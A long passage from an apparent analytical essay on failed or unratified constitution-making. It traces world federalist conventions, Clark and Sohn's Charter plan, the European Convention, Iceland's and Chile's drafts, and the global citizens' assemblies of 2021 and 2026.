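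Other critics thought the movement had been doomed from the start. The political scientist John Spanier argued, much as Niebuhr had, that people would obey a world government only if a global consensus already existed. The historian Arthur Schlesinger observed that even American unity came less from the Constitution than from the Civil War. Alan Cranston, Meyer's successor as president, replied that people set up governments because they have to live together and find it hard to do so peacefully. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a government requires friendship among its people, but it does not explain why a powerful state would submit to a common government when it could still defend itself.

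### Clark and Sohn's rewritten Charter

After the peoples' convention was discredited, Usborne and others put more effort into parliaments and the UN. In August 1953 the World Movement and an international association of parliamentarians held congresses in Copenhagen. *Towards One World?*, a New Zealand article published the week before, reported that both would discuss a plan to amend the Charter when it came up for review in 1955. The review conference never took place.

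*World Peace through World Law* (1958), by Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, rewrote the UN Charter article by article. It was the most thorough plan for Charter reform, but it had little immediate prospect of success. Clark was a Wall Street lawyer who had advised presidents, and Sohn taught international law at Harvard. Clark had summed up his reasoning a few years earlier: "No stable peace without disarmament; no disarmament without limited world government."

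They wanted to replace one vote per country in the General Assembly with a scale based on population, wealth, education and traditional rank among the powers. Baratta gives the main steps:

| Country | Representatives |
|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, China, India | 30 each |
| Britain, France, West Germany, Japan | 16 each |
| Smaller nations | 8, falling by steps to 1 |
| Total | 625 |

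This was a compromise between representing states equally and representing people equally. China and India had more than a third of the world's population but would have had less than 10 per cent of the seats. A state of 200,000 people with one representative would have had about seventy times as much representation per person as India. The scale favoured rich countries, and Clark and Sohn hoped this would make it acceptable to the countries with the most power to refuse. They wanted voters to elect the representatives but were prepared to let parliaments, monarchs or communist parties appoint them where free elections were impossible.

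Countries would declare their weapons during a preparatory period. Each would then disarm by cutting its forces by a tenth a year for ten years, while UN inspectors checked the cuts and a UN peace force grew. This addressed part of the dispute that had defeated the Baruch Plan, because equal percentage cuts would have kept the two sides' relative strength roughly constant and neither would have had to disarm first. But inspectors would still have learned where the Soviet Union's weapons were, which it feared.

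Like any amendment, the rewritten Charter would also have needed ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. Baratta suggests relaxing this rule, as the Philadelphia delegates relaxed theirs, so that ratification by a large majority of states, including three or four of the five, would be enough. But a disarmament plan that left out either the United States or the Soviet Union would have had little value, and the other would almost certainly have refused to disarm.

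Clark and Sohn's book became a standard work for federalists and influenced later academic studies of world order. Yoder sees it as a retreat from political action into scholarship. The retreat seems understandable, given how little the mass campaign had achieved by then.

### From Interlaken to Innsbruck

New organisers took up the idea of a peoples' convention in the late 1950s. Thane Read, an economist in Arizona, circulated an appeal asking countries to send delegates to a world constitutional convention. Philip Isely, who ran a health-food business in Colorado with his wife Margaret, led a committee that became the World Constitution and Parliament Association in 1966. Martin Luther King, Bertrand Russell and the presidents of Pakistan and Costa Rica signed appeals for the convention.

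The organisers tried to correct one weakness of the Geneva plan by inviting governments as well as peoples. At a preparatory congress in Milan in 1965, they argued over which should have more power, and decided to hold a meeting of government delegates alongside a "Peoples World Parliament". This would have been an advance if governments had taken part, but a president could easily sign an appeal without committing the country to accept the outcome.

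About 200 people from 27 countries met at Interlaken in Switzerland on 27 August 1968. They moved to Wolfach in West Germany a week later and finished on 12 September. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia just before the meeting kept the expected East European delegates away.

The 1968 convention only set up a commission to draft the Constitution for the Federation of Earth, according to supporters' own chronology, though supporters often credit the convention with writing it. In early 1972 Isely and three lawyers, from India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, began work from a 19-page outline by Isely. They published a first draft in 1974 and revised it in 1976 after receiving comments.

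A second assembly, with 138 delegates from 25 countries, met at Innsbruck in Austria in June 1977. It debated the text clause by clause and adopted it unanimously on 27 June. The delegates had not been sent to defend any country's oil, army or share of the seats, so they could settle these matters without the hard bargaining that a real agreement would have required. At Philadelphia in 1787, the delegates represented states with conflicting interests, and three of those present at the end refused to sign.

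A third assembly met in Sri Lanka in 1978–79 and issued a statement defending the people's right to convene such a body. A fourth met in Portugal in 1991 and made minor amendments.

### The Constitution for the Federation of Earth

The constitution provides for a parliament of three houses. Voters in 1,000 electoral districts would elect the House of Peoples, national governments or legislatures would fill the House of Nations, and the House of Counsellors would consist of experts nominated by universities and similar bodies. The federation would disarm its members and use a civilian police force to enforce its laws against individuals.

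Article 17 sets out how the constitution would come into force. The first stage of world government can begin in any of three ways:

- 25 countries ratify, each with more than 100,000 people.
- Ten such countries ratify, along with voters in 50 additional electoral districts.
- Voters in 100 districts ratify by referendum, even if no country does.

The last option is the boldest, because it would let about a tenth of humanity start a world government without any state's consent. The first could involve even fewer people, since the 25 smallest qualifying countries have only about ten million between them. The government would acquire its full powers only after much wider ratification. One way to reach that stage is ratification by 80 per cent of countries, containing at least 90 per cent of the world's people. India and China each now have more than a sixth of the world's population, so either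 could block this route by staying out.

No state has ratified the constitution, nor has any electoral district in an official referendum. Its supporters sent copies to the UN and national governments, and many individuals have signed personal ratifications, which do not legally bind their countries. The low threshold made little difference because it helps only when some states already want to join. The Philadelphia convention's threshold of nine states worked partly because most of the thirteen had strong reasons to form a union. A small country that ratified Isely's constitution would have taken on obligations to a federation that had neither the money nor the force to protect it.

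The constitution also allows a provisional government to start work before ratification. On this basis the association has held sessions of a Provisional World Parliament since 1982, when Muhammad Zafarullah Khan, a former president of the UN General Assembly, opened the first in Brighton. India's president, Zail Singh, opened the second in New Delhi. Nine of the sixteen sessions up to 2025 were in India, and one was in Libya in 2006, under Muammar Gaddafi. The members call their decisions "World Legislative Acts", but no state recognises these as law.

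### Working without a government as convener

The organisers had serious arguments for going ahead without governments. Governments benefit from the system that federalists want to change, so they might never call a convention themselves. Sieyès had argued that anyone may call one when the nation is in danger, and nuclear war threatened everyone. Isely's group also claimed that starting outside the UN would avoid disrupting it with quarrels about the Charter, and that the General Assembly might join later. Farmer had expected the elections to create a "moral opinion" strong enough to persuade officials.

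This argument depended on the elections, because governments would have found it hard to dismiss a vote by tens of millions of people, even one with no legal force. But the organisers had no access to electoral registers or polling stations, and officials felt no pressure to provide them without a large vote. Famous sponsors could not make up for the missing votes, since they spoke only for themselves.

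The conventions produced a complete text for others to criticise, kept campaigners in different countries in contact, and gave the idea some publicity, but they could not require anyone to attend or obey. In 1972 an "emergency council" of the movement outlawed nuclear weapons by decree, with no effect on any country's arsenal. When the Provisional World Parliament met in Miami Beach in 1987, the US State Department refused visas to about 100 of its delegates, mostly from India, Sri Lanka and Africa.

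### The movement in 2025–2026

The Provisional World Parliament held its sixteenth session in Pondicherry, India, in December 2025. It declared a planetary emergency, called for a fifth constituent assembly, and adopted nineteen acts, bringing the total to 91.

Most federalist organisations now work with governments. The body that met at Montreux, now called the World Federalist Movement, has its secretariat in New York. Its American member, Citizens for Global Solutions, succeeded the United World Federalists. Charter reform has regained some diplomatic support through the campaign for an Article 109 conference. Baratta has more recently defended the Atlantic federalists' preference for starting with democracies, concluding from the end of the Cold War that Streit was right and Clark wrong about universal membership. Starting with democracies may make a union easier to form, but it would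 exclude China and Russia and so fail to address the danger that started the movement, war between great powers.

The federalists' most important practical success came through an ordinary treaty. The World Federalist Movement helped to organise the coalition of groups that campaigned for the International Criminal Court. Governments agreed to create the court in 1998, and it began work in 2002 after 60 states had ratified its statute. It tries individuals for genocide and war crimes, putting into practice the principle that world law should apply to people directly. It has no police of its own, and the United States, Russia, China and India have not joined.

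## Drafts that failed at ratification: the European Convention, Iceland and Chile

Unlike the federalists' conventions, which had no government behind them, the European Convention of 2002–03, Iceland's Constitutional Council and Chile's two constitutional assemblies all had official conveners, public money and a legal route to adoption. Each finished a text, but none came into force. ConstitutionNet's *How Constitution-making Fails and What We Can Learn from It* separates processes in which the parties cannot agree on a text from those in which they finish one but fail to get it approved. These cases belong to the second group. Voters in two of 25 countries blocked the European text, parliament blocked Iceland's, and the national electorate rejected both of Chile's.

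### The European Convention, 2002–2003

In December 2001 the leaders of the European Union's fifteen member states met at Laeken, in Brussels, and called a Convention on the Future of Europe. Thirteen more countries were waiting to join, and few people thought the existing treaties would work well with so many members. According to Reh and Scholl's *The Convention on the Future of Europe* (2005), the leaders gave the Convention 61 questions. It could answer with a list of options or, if its members agreed, with recommendations. Governments would then negotiate a treaty among themselves in the usual way.

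The Convention had 105 full members:

- 56 from national parliaments, two for each member state and candidate country
- 28 from governments, one for each country
- 16 from the European Parliament
- 2 from the European Commission, the Union's executive
- a chairman and two vice-chairmen, appointed by the leaders at Laeken

Parliamentarians therefore held 72 of the 105 seats, but they had much less weight in the presidium, the steering group of twelve that prepared the texts. Half its members represented governments or owed their posts to the leaders at Laeken. Kleine (2005), in *The Accoucheurs of the Constitutional Treaty*, adds that three quarters came from the founding and southern member states, which had a reputation for favouring integration. The candidate countries had only an observer.

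The chairman, former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted the Convention to produce one complete text with everyone's support, because governments would find that much harder to take apart than a list of options. When some members of the European Parliament asked for straw polls, Giscard refused to allow any votes. He argued that one vote would lead to constant demands for more, and that the Convention's membership did not reflect the size of each country's population. The Convention would decide by consensus, and he and the presidium would declare when it had reached one.

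The Convention spent most of its first six months listening to members' general views. Eleven working groups then studied particular subjects, and drafting began in earnest in January 2003. The Convention held 26 plenary sessions and heard more than 1,800 speeches, according to *Reports on the plenary sessions of the European Convention* (2003), published by COMECE, a body of Catholic bishops, with Protestant partners. The historian Pierre Gerbet writes in *The European Convention* that 98 of the 105 members backed the draft on 13 June.

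Scholars disagree about how much of this was Giscard's doing. Tsebelis and Proksch (2007), in *The Art of Political Manipulation in the European Convention*, give him most of the credit. They argue that he limited the number of amendments with tight deadlines, controlled repeated revisions of the text, and defined consensus himself. Without these tactics, they argue, the Convention might have produced nothing, or a text whose parts reflected different majorities. *Leadership in the European Convention* accepts that he shaped the form of the result but denies that he determined its substance on the Union's institutions, where the Convention came to resemble ordinary bargaining between governments.

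The second view seems more accurate on the institutions. According to Gerbet, the French and German foreign ministers joined the Convention in late 2002, and their governments then made a joint proposal. It combined the full-time president France wanted for the European Council, where national leaders meet, with Germany's preference for a Commission president elected by the European Parliament. Both ideas went into the draft. Giscard also stayed in contact with governments throughout, so some of his apparent influence came from knowing what they would accept.

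Unlike the American and French assemblies that Elster studied, the Convention never took control from its conveners. It asked the leaders for more time and received one month, for technical drafting only. Reh and Scholl compare the Convention with Elster's model and find that it stretched its mandate but never challenged the governments' right to decide. Those governments were elected and the Union was not collapsing, so the delegates had no failed regime to rebel against.

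Governments kept most of the draft but reopened the parts about their own power. Their talks broke down in December 2003, partly because Spain and Poland wanted to keep the generous voting weights they had won in the Treaty of Nice. Dehousse, Coussens and colleagues (2004), in *The Results of the Intergovernmental Conference*, set out what had changed by the time of the final deal in June 2004:

- **Voting.** The Convention wanted laws to pass with the support of half the member states, representing 60 per cent of the population. Governments raised these figures to 55 and 65 per cent. They also required at least four states to block a law, so that three large ones could not do it alone.
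- **The Commission.** The Convention proposed fifteen voting members, with non-voting colleagues from the other countries. Governments preferred one full member per country until 2014, and a smaller Commission after that.
- **Legislation.** Governments dropped a proposed council of ministers that would have dealt with all laws, and kept their vetoes over some tax and budget decisions.

### The French and Dutch referendums

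All 25 members of the enlarged Union had to ratify the Constitutional Treaty. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so was about 28 per cent.

The drafters also did not know who would ratify the text. President Chirac announced a French referendum in July 2004, a year after the Convention finished and a month after governments settled the text. The Dutch senate passed the bill for an advisory referendum only in January 2005. Voters therefore acquired a veto only after the negotiators had bargained carefully with governments and parliaments.

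France rejected the treaty on 29 May 2005, with 54.9 per cent against on a turnout of 69.7 per cent (House of Commons Library, 2005). Three days later the Dutch rejected it by 61.5 per cent to 38.5, according to IFES, an organisation that supports elections. Several other countries, including Britain, then shelved their own referendums.

Many French people who voted no did not think they were ending the project. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *29th May 2005 a devastated landscape* cites an exit poll in which 39 per cent of no voters said they expected their vote to lead to a better constitution. Voting no also seemed to carry little risk, because the existing treaties would stay in force. New York, by contrast, could have been left outside a new union if it had rejected the US Constitution in 1788.

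The Convention had done little to win these voters over. It met in public and put its documents online, but two months after it opened, only 28 per cent of people in an official survey had heard of it. Reh and Scholl suggest that the ban on voting contributed to this, because a body that never votes gives journalists few conflicts to report. Working without votes helped the Convention influence governments, but it may have hurt the Convention with the public.

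Governments carried most of the rejected constitution's content into the Lisbon Treaty, signed in December 2007. They dropped the word "constitution" and the articles on the flag and anthem, renamed the planned foreign minister, and amended the old treaties instead of replacing them. They kept the full-time president of the European Council and the voting rule of 55 per cent of states and 65 per cent of population. The House of Commons European Scrutiny Committee, in *European Union Intergovernmental Conference* (2007), judged the new treaty "substantially equivalent" to the rejected one. Giscard d'Estaing, in *The EU Treaty is the same as the Constitution*, agreed that the difference was "one of approach, rather than content".

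This time the French and Dutch parliaments ratified the treaty without a referendum. Only Ireland held one. The Irish voted no in 2008, then yes in 2009 after other governments promised, among other things, that every country would keep its commissioner. The treaty took effect that December. Europe's leaders had failed to adopt a constitution in the name of the people, but they had obtained most of the institutions they wanted through an ordinary treaty.

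### Iceland, 2010–2013

Iceland's main banks collapsed in October 2008, and protests brought down the government a few months later. The country still had its 1944 constitution, which closely followed Denmark's, and politicians had long promised to replace it. Many Icelanders blamed the political parties for the crash, so the process for drafting a new constitution limited their role.

On 6 November 2010 a National Forum of about 950 people, drawn at random from Iceland's population register, spent a day discussing the values a new constitution should express. Three weeks later voters chose a constitutional assembly of 25 from 522 candidates. Members of parliament could not stand. Turnout was about 37 per cent. In January 2011 the Supreme Court annulled the election because of procedural flaws, such as numbered ballot papers that might have been traceable, though nobody had shown that the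 flaws changed the result. Parliament then appointed the winners to a Constitutional Council with the same task. One declined, and the next candidate took the seat.

This solution allowed the project to continue but weakened the members' claim to speak for the people. The election they had won no longer counted, and they now owed their seats to the parliament whose powers they were about to rewrite.

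The Council worked for about four months. It published successive drafts online and received several thousand comments from the public, many through Facebook, before approving the final text unanimously in July 2011. The bill would have made natural resources not already in private hands the permanent property of the nation, which threatened the companies that held fishing quotas. It would also have given every vote equal weight, which would have reduced the influence of rural districts that had more seats than their population justified. Ten per cent of voters would have been able to force a referendum on a new law.

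Parliament showed little enthusiasm for the bill. openDemocracy's *Democracy on ice* recounts that parliament did not respond to calls to have the text translated for foreign experts, and a private society paid for a translation instead. Elster and Ginsburg were among those who then commented on it. The article also says that the Independence and Progressive parties, then in opposition, filibustered to prevent a referendum on the day of the June 2012 presidential election, when turnout would have been high.

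The advisory referendum took place on 20 October instead. About half the electorate voted, and two thirds of them wanted the Council's proposals to form the basis of a new constitution. Statistics Iceland (2013) puts the electoral roll at 236,850, so yes voters made up about 31 per cent of it. They had also approved only a basis for a constitution, so parliament had some room to claim that the wording was still open.

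Under the 1944 constitution, parliament had to pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between, so the bill needed a first vote before the April 2013 election. According to a furious account by a supporter of the bill (Verfassungsblog, 2013), an email campaign by citizens persuaded 32 of the 63 members to declare publicly that they wanted to adopt it, but the bill never came to a vote. Parliament instead approved a temporary alternative route for amendments, which required a two-thirds majority in parliament and then the support of 40 per cent of the whole electorate in a referendum.

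The Verfassungsblog article objects that this would require a turnout of at least 80 per cent, but that is true only if opinion is evenly divided. With a two-to-one majority like the one in 2012, a turnout of 60 per cent would be enough. The 2012 vote would still have failed, because turnout was well below that.

The members who held back had some justification, since replies to an email campaign did not guarantee votes and the opposition could have filibustered the bill again until the session ended. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, had also warned that the proposed institutions were complicated and might lead to deadlock. These were good reasons to revise the text, but hardly reasons to avoid a vote altogether. The Independence and Progressive parties won the April election and let the bill drop.

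The process failed because the bill had to be ratified by parliament, which stood to lose from it. The Icelandic Council could not bypass parliament as the Philadelphia delegates had bypassed the state legislatures. Keeping the parties out of the drafting had made it easier for the public to influence the text, which fits Hudson's finding that strong parties tend to ignore such input. But it also meant no party had made concessions for the bill or had much reason to fight for it. By 2013 the economy was recovering, and the anger that had started the process had faded.

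### Chile's two drafts, 2021–2023

Chile adopted its constitution in 1980, under the dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet, though later governments amended it heavily. After mass protests in October 2019, most parties in Congress agreed to let voters decide whether to replace it. In October 2020, 78 per cent voted to replace it, and almost as many voted for a convention whose members would all be elected for the purpose.

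Chile's convention of 2021–22 had 155 members. The rules guaranteed nearly equal numbers of men and women and reserved 17 seats for indigenous peoples. Independents could run on joint lists, as parties did, and won many seats. Congress had left the members free to write what they liked, provided that the new text respected the country's republican and democratic character, final court judgments and treaties in force, and that each article won a two-thirds majority.

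The two-thirds rule did not force left and right to compromise, because the main right-wing list won only 37 seats and it took 52 to block an article. The left and the independents could therefore write the constitution without the right. Their 388-article draft described Chile as a "plurinational" state, recognised indigenous systems of justice and replaced the Senate with a weaker regional chamber. On 4 September 2022, 61.9 per cent of voters rejected the draft.

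Fewer than half of those eligible voted in the 2021 election for the convention, which was voluntary, but turnout reached about 86 per cent in the final referendum, where voting was compulsory. The people who had stayed at home in 2021 were much less keen on radical change than those who had voted, so the convention was a poor guide to what the referendum voters would accept.

Congress designed the second process to prevent a repeat. The parties first agreed on twelve principles, including that Chile would remain a unitary state with a two-chamber Congress and an independent central bank, and that the text would recognise indigenous peoples as part of a single Chilean nation. A commission of 24 experts appointed by Congress wrote a first draft, an elected council amended it, and a panel of 14 lawyers could strike out anything that broke the principles.

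| | Convention, 2021–22 | Council, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Elected members | 155 | 51 |
| Who wrote the first draft | The members | 24 appointed experts |
| Limits on content | A few general ones | Twelve principles, policed by a panel |
| Majority needed | Two thirds | Three fifths |
| Side able to act alone | Left and independents | Right |
| Voters against the text | 61.9% | 55.8% |

The council election of May 2023 upset the plan. Couso (2024) calls the result an "unexpected turn to the far right". The Republican Party, which had never wanted to replace the 1980 constitution, won 23 of the 51 seats, and the traditional right won 11. Together they had 34 votes, three more than they needed and exactly enough to meet the earlier two-thirds rule.

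The experts, who came from across the political spectrum, had agreed on a moderate draft. The council's majority added conservative policies to it, including a clause protecting unborn life that might have restricted access to abortion. On 17 December 2023, 55.8 per cent of voters rejected the amended draft. Bisarya (2023) points out in *On Constitutions and Democratic Backsliding* that Chad held a referendum on the same day on a constitution drafted under a military junta. That constitution passed easily, so ratification is a poor measure of whether a process was good.

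### Why the voters said no

New constitutions usually win their referendums, but Chilean voters rejected two in a row. *Gambling on the Constitution* (2024) tested the second draft with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between packages of randomly varied provisions so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one. Most provisions were fairly popular, but most voters disliked the abortion clause, and the study concludes that opposition to it was decisive.

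Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez, in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*, also used a conjoint experiment but reached a different conclusion about Chile's constitutional referendum. They found that second-order considerations, meaning attitudes to matters other than the text's content, mattered more than earlier research would predict. Voters can easily treat a constitutional referendum as a judgment on the current government or the people who drafted the text.

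The length of the drafts probably made ratification harder. Guiloff and Lovera observe that constitutional clauses are usually broad enough to accommodate different political positions, whereas the Chilean drafters tended to write detailed provisions. Voters in a referendum must accept or reject the whole text. Suppose it contains five contentious clauses, each acceptable to 88 per cent of voters. If a different 12 per cent votes no because of each clause, the text loses by 60 per cent to 40.

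The twelve principles appear to have worked on the matters they covered, since the second draft kept the Senate and did not call Chile plurinational. Voters still rejected it, as they had rejected the more loosely constrained first draft. No list of principles can anticipate every divisive clause, and these left a determined majority plenty of room. In both assemblies, one side of Chilean politics had enough seats to ignore the other. The rules for electing members were also upstream constraints, and they seem to have mattered more than the limits on content.

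Two cases are too few to show whether the constraints helped. The second process also differed from the first in its electorate, size, use of experts and political majority, so the effect of any one difference cannot be isolated. Its constraints were also a reaction to the first failure, and by then many Chileans were tired of the subject. The margin of defeat fell from about 24 percentage points to 12, perhaps because of the constraints and perhaps for other reasons. Nobody knows how the experts' own draft would have done, because it was never put to voters.

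### Who enforces the limits?

Constraints on a constitution's content also need someone to enforce them. In *Constraining Constitution-Making*, Chilton, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the public would do so, using a survey experiment in Chile before the vote on the first draft. They distinguish substantive constraints, on what a constitution may contain, from procedural and institutional ones. Most respondents supported constraints in the abstract, but most also supported a popular initiative that violated them by proposing to nationalise the country's mines.

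Chilton and colleagues infer that public opinion may not keep an assembly within its limits. This is plausible, since it is easy to endorse a rule until it blocks something one wants. Mining was a demanding test, however. Copper is Chile's main export, and Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the large copper mines in 1971, so respondents might have defended the limits more firmly against a less familiar policy. A survey also cannot show what people would do after months of campaigning, with opponents explaining the harm the violation might do.

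The same researchers' interviews and other fieldwork in Chile suggested that political parties were better at enforcing the constraints. Parties restrained convention members who wanted to ignore them. Unlike individual voters, parties have reason to do this because they expect to negotiate with one another for years and may need the rules when they are in the minority. The convention did vote down the nationalisation proposal. But parties can restrain only their own members, and many of those elected in 2021 belonged to no party. In 2023 the parties were much stronger, and the largest pushed the text to the right within the agreed limits.

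### Participation and elite bargaining

Supporters of participation think a constitution gains legitimacy from the people who help make it. Drawing on Chile, Heiss and Suárez-Cao (2024) argue in *Constitution-Making in the 21st Century* that this legitimacy increasingly requires a role for groups that ordinary politics leaves out. The case for participation is strong where the established parties have lost public trust. In 2019 a text negotiated privately by Chile's party leaders would have had little credibility with the protesters, and in Iceland many people blamed the parties for the crash. A draft's failure also does not prove that the public was wrong to want a part in writing it.

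Sethi, in *Looking beyond the constituent power theory*, rejects the idea that constitutions draw their authority from the people as a whole. He argues that this idea does not fit most modern constitution-making and is too easy for authoritarian rulers to exploit. He proposes fair bargaining among elites instead. Tushnet (2023), in *The Politics of Constitution-Making*, gives a more descriptive account of constitutions as bargains among groups that each see an advantage in a stable order, at least for a time.

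Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer, who also favour agreements among rival elites, doubt that taking part in drafting gives citizens much power to defend a constitution later. People who disagreed about religion or class before the process will usually still disagree afterwards, and they struggle to sustain a protest without parties or other organisations to lead them. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer also criticise the evidence for participation from Eisenstadt and colleagues, because they count freely elected drafters as popular involvement even if the public had no direct say. By that standard, Sweden's 1974 constitution could count as participatory, although its drafters never involved citizens directly.

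The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about whether a process is fair and the other about whether its text is adopted. A fair process does not ensure adoption and is not required for it, since a deal among elites can take effect even if it is unfair to those it leaves out. The elite-bargaining view explains well why Iceland's draft was not adopted. The Council consulted the public more openly than almost any earlier drafting body, but it had made no deal with the parties that controlled parliament. The same view explains much of what happened in Chile, where neither majority felt any need to bargain with the other side.

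The European case is harder for this view to explain. The Constitutional Treaty had the support of 25 governments and most of the main parties in France and the Netherlands, which is about as broad an elite agreement as one could hope for. It failed because voters could also block it. Replying that the voters should have been part of the bargain risks making the theory true by definition, since any failure would then show that somebody with a veto had been left out. To be useful, the theory has to identify the blockers in advance, and in 2003 the Convention could not have known for certain that French voters would be among them.

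The bargain did make a difference after the defeat, because Europe's governments still wanted what they had agreed and most of them could ratify it through their parliaments. The supporters of Iceland's draft had won a referendum by two to one, but they could not bring it into force because parliament would not vote on it.

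## Global citizens' assemblies, 2021–2026

The European, Icelandic and Chilean drafts failed because those who had to approve them refused. Global citizens' assemblies don't need such approval because they only give advice. Civil society groups have held two, each with about a hundred members, on the climate and ecological crisis in 2021 and on food and climate in 2026. Neither tried to write a constitution, but both tested a way of choosing members for a global assembly without the electoral registers and polling stations that the world federalists of 1950 had needed and could not get.

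### How a world lottery works

National organisers usually draw names from a list of residents or addresses, as Iceland did for its National Forum. The world has no such list, so a global lottery has to draw places first and then find people near them. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* sets out the procedure for 2026, a refinement of the one from 2021:

1. **Drawing places.** A computer program picks random points on a map. It uses a NASA population database, so a point is more likely to land where many people live. In 2026 the organisers set a maximum for each country and UN region, required at least 60 countries, and gave slightly more weight to those most vulnerable to climate change.
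2. **Finding hosts.** Regional teams look for a trusted community organisation near each point.
3. **Recruiting candidates.** Each host finds five to ten people who are willing to take part. In 2021 the number was four to six, from within 200 kilometres of the point, a limit that Morán, Stasiak and colleagues also describe.
4. **Balancing the group.** A second program picks one candidate from each point, so that the members together resemble the world's population in sex, age, education and other traits.

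The last step works because the program has so many possible assemblies to choose from. Five candidates at each of 100 points give 5^100 combinations, or about 8 × 10^69. The 2021 assembly matched its targets very closely. Women made up 50 per cent of the members against a target of 49.6, and people aged 60 or over made up 17 per cent against 18.1. But matching each trait separately does not guarantee the right combinations of traits. An assembly could have enough women and enough people over 60, yet hardly any women over 60.

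In 2021, after recruitment, the hosts also provided computers and internet connections. They translated the learning materials and interpreted to and from English during the sessions, because the organisers wanted everyone to take part in their first language. Members met online in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker, and all 100 met together on Saturdays. Editors then combined the groups' notes into a draft for everyone to vote on.

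Interpretation also took a lot of time. The Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* told facilitators to ask speakers to pause after every sentence or two. If interpreting takes as long as speaking and the facilitator says nothing, five members sharing a three-hour session have at most 18 minutes each to speak.

### The 2021 Global Assembly

The Central Circle, a group of ten people from the founding organisations, led the first assembly and raised the money for it; no government convened it. The assembly's 100 members came from 49 countries and territories and had to work out a fair and effective response to climate change and the wider damage to nature. They met for 68 hours in 20 sessions between 7 October and 18 December, and only two dropped out. On 1 November they presented a draft "People's Declaration" at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow, and they approved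 a revised version in December.

The fullest assessment is *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 48 interviews, surveys of the members, and observation of the sessions. It was not entirely independent, because Nicole Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees and her university was a founding partner. However, none of the evaluators had designed the project or made decisions in it. The report is still quite critical, and its criticisms carry more weight because the evaluators were sympathetic to the idea. They chose to interview mainly disadvantaged members, so they heard less from those who had an easier time.

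They found that recruitment had been less random than the lottery suggested. Hosts were supposed to find people at least two steps removed from themselves, but some recruited friends, colleagues or people they knew from language courses. Many had little choice, because Covid lockdowns ruled out knocking on doors in many places and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event. One Latin American host thought it too dangerous to recruit people in the street. Curato and colleagues add that in a close-knit community everyone may know the host anyway. Still, people who know a campaigning organisation are probably more sympathetic to its causes than their neighbours are, and balancing the group by age and sex does not correct for this.

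The draw of places also had odd results. China and India received 18 points each, in line with their populations. But Singapore, with 0.07 per cent of the world's population, had a member, while Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, with about 350 million people between them, had none. Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change, also had none.

Members learned a great deal, but they deliberated less than the organisers had hoped. Many compared the assembly to a classroom, with the facilitator as the teacher. Most experts had recorded their talks in advance, so members had little chance to question them. Members were also very polite to one another. One member from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island, but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member of their group. Campaigners want to make ecocide,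 the severe destruction of nature, a crime. This became one of the declaration's main recommendations, although the groups had barely discussed how such a law would work.

The organisers' own surveys were more favourable. Mellier and Wilson (2023) report in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* that the share of members who felt they understood others' perspectives very well rose from 28 to 60 per cent. At the end, 95 per cent felt that the others respected what they had to say. These results suggest mutual respect, but a group can also score well on both questions by avoiding disagreement.

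Taking part was much harder for some members than for others. One woman in South America rode twelve kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and interpreter, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Members were paid, but Curato and colleagues point out that payment does not fully protect casual workers, who may lose a job by missing a day, or farmers, who may lose a crop.

### Influence at Glasgow

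The UN secretary-general endorsed the assembly, and the COP26 president, Alok Sharma, called it "a fantastic initiative" at its launch, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021). Its representatives spoke at five events in the part of the conference venue reserved for accredited participants.

Although the assembly won praise, Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it affected climate policy. Nobody had agreed in advance how its conclusions would reach the negotiators, and the members had only a draft when the summit opened. The advisers had also kept the question broad because they thought citizens should give moral guidance and leave detailed policy to experts. As a result, the assembly's statements were broad and hard to apply to particular items under negotiation.

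Organisers in the Central Circle told the evaluators that they mainly wanted to prove that a global assembly was possible, and that they expected institutions to ignore its recommendations. They succeeded, but some publicity had promised that the assembly would influence COP26, and some assembly members were disappointed. Mellier and Wilson, who had helped to organise the assembly, concede that its impact on institutions was probably limited, and report that members became more pessimistic after watching the summit.

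### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

The second assembly had 105 members from about 60 countries and territories. They met online in 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026, usually twice a week. They considered what changes, if any, people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change.

The organisers had dealt with some of the earlier criticisms. The question was narrower, the lottery favoured vulnerable countries, and the advisers on method included one of the 2021 evaluators and a former member. The assembly also had a link with a government. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* presents it as support for Brazil's plan to create a "Citizens' Track" in the UN climate talks. Brazil held the presidency of COP30, the November 2025 summit, but that summit had ended before the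 assembly first met, so the assembly's recommendations could only influence later talks.

Most information about the results comes from the organisers. Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, which convened the assembly, reports in *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) that members agreed on 22 "Calls to Action", each with at least 85 per cent support. One call would direct at least three quarters of farm subsidies to sustainable practices instead of rewarding output. Another would protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming. Members also rejected the idea that shoppers should bear the main burden of change.

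Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming together rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly, a net change of about 30 people. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same people answered before and after, and the sampling error on such a change would be roughly ten points. Wilson credits time and evidence, and writes that "nobody engineered that". He may be right, but the figure alone is not enough to establish this, because members might also have responded to the choice of experts or to the kind of pressure to agree seen in 2021. A comparison group that answered the same questions without taking part would help to show how much the assembly changed opinions, but not which part of it was responsible.

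The organisers have published a report on the assembly's methods and results, but there seems to be no independent evaluation comparable to the one for 2021. This is a serious gap because hosts again chose the candidates, and the problems in 2021 became known largely because outsiders interviewed members and observed sessions. Near-unanimous support for 22 proposals could mean that people from very different places came to agree, but it could also mean that editors had removed anything contentious or that dissenters gave way.

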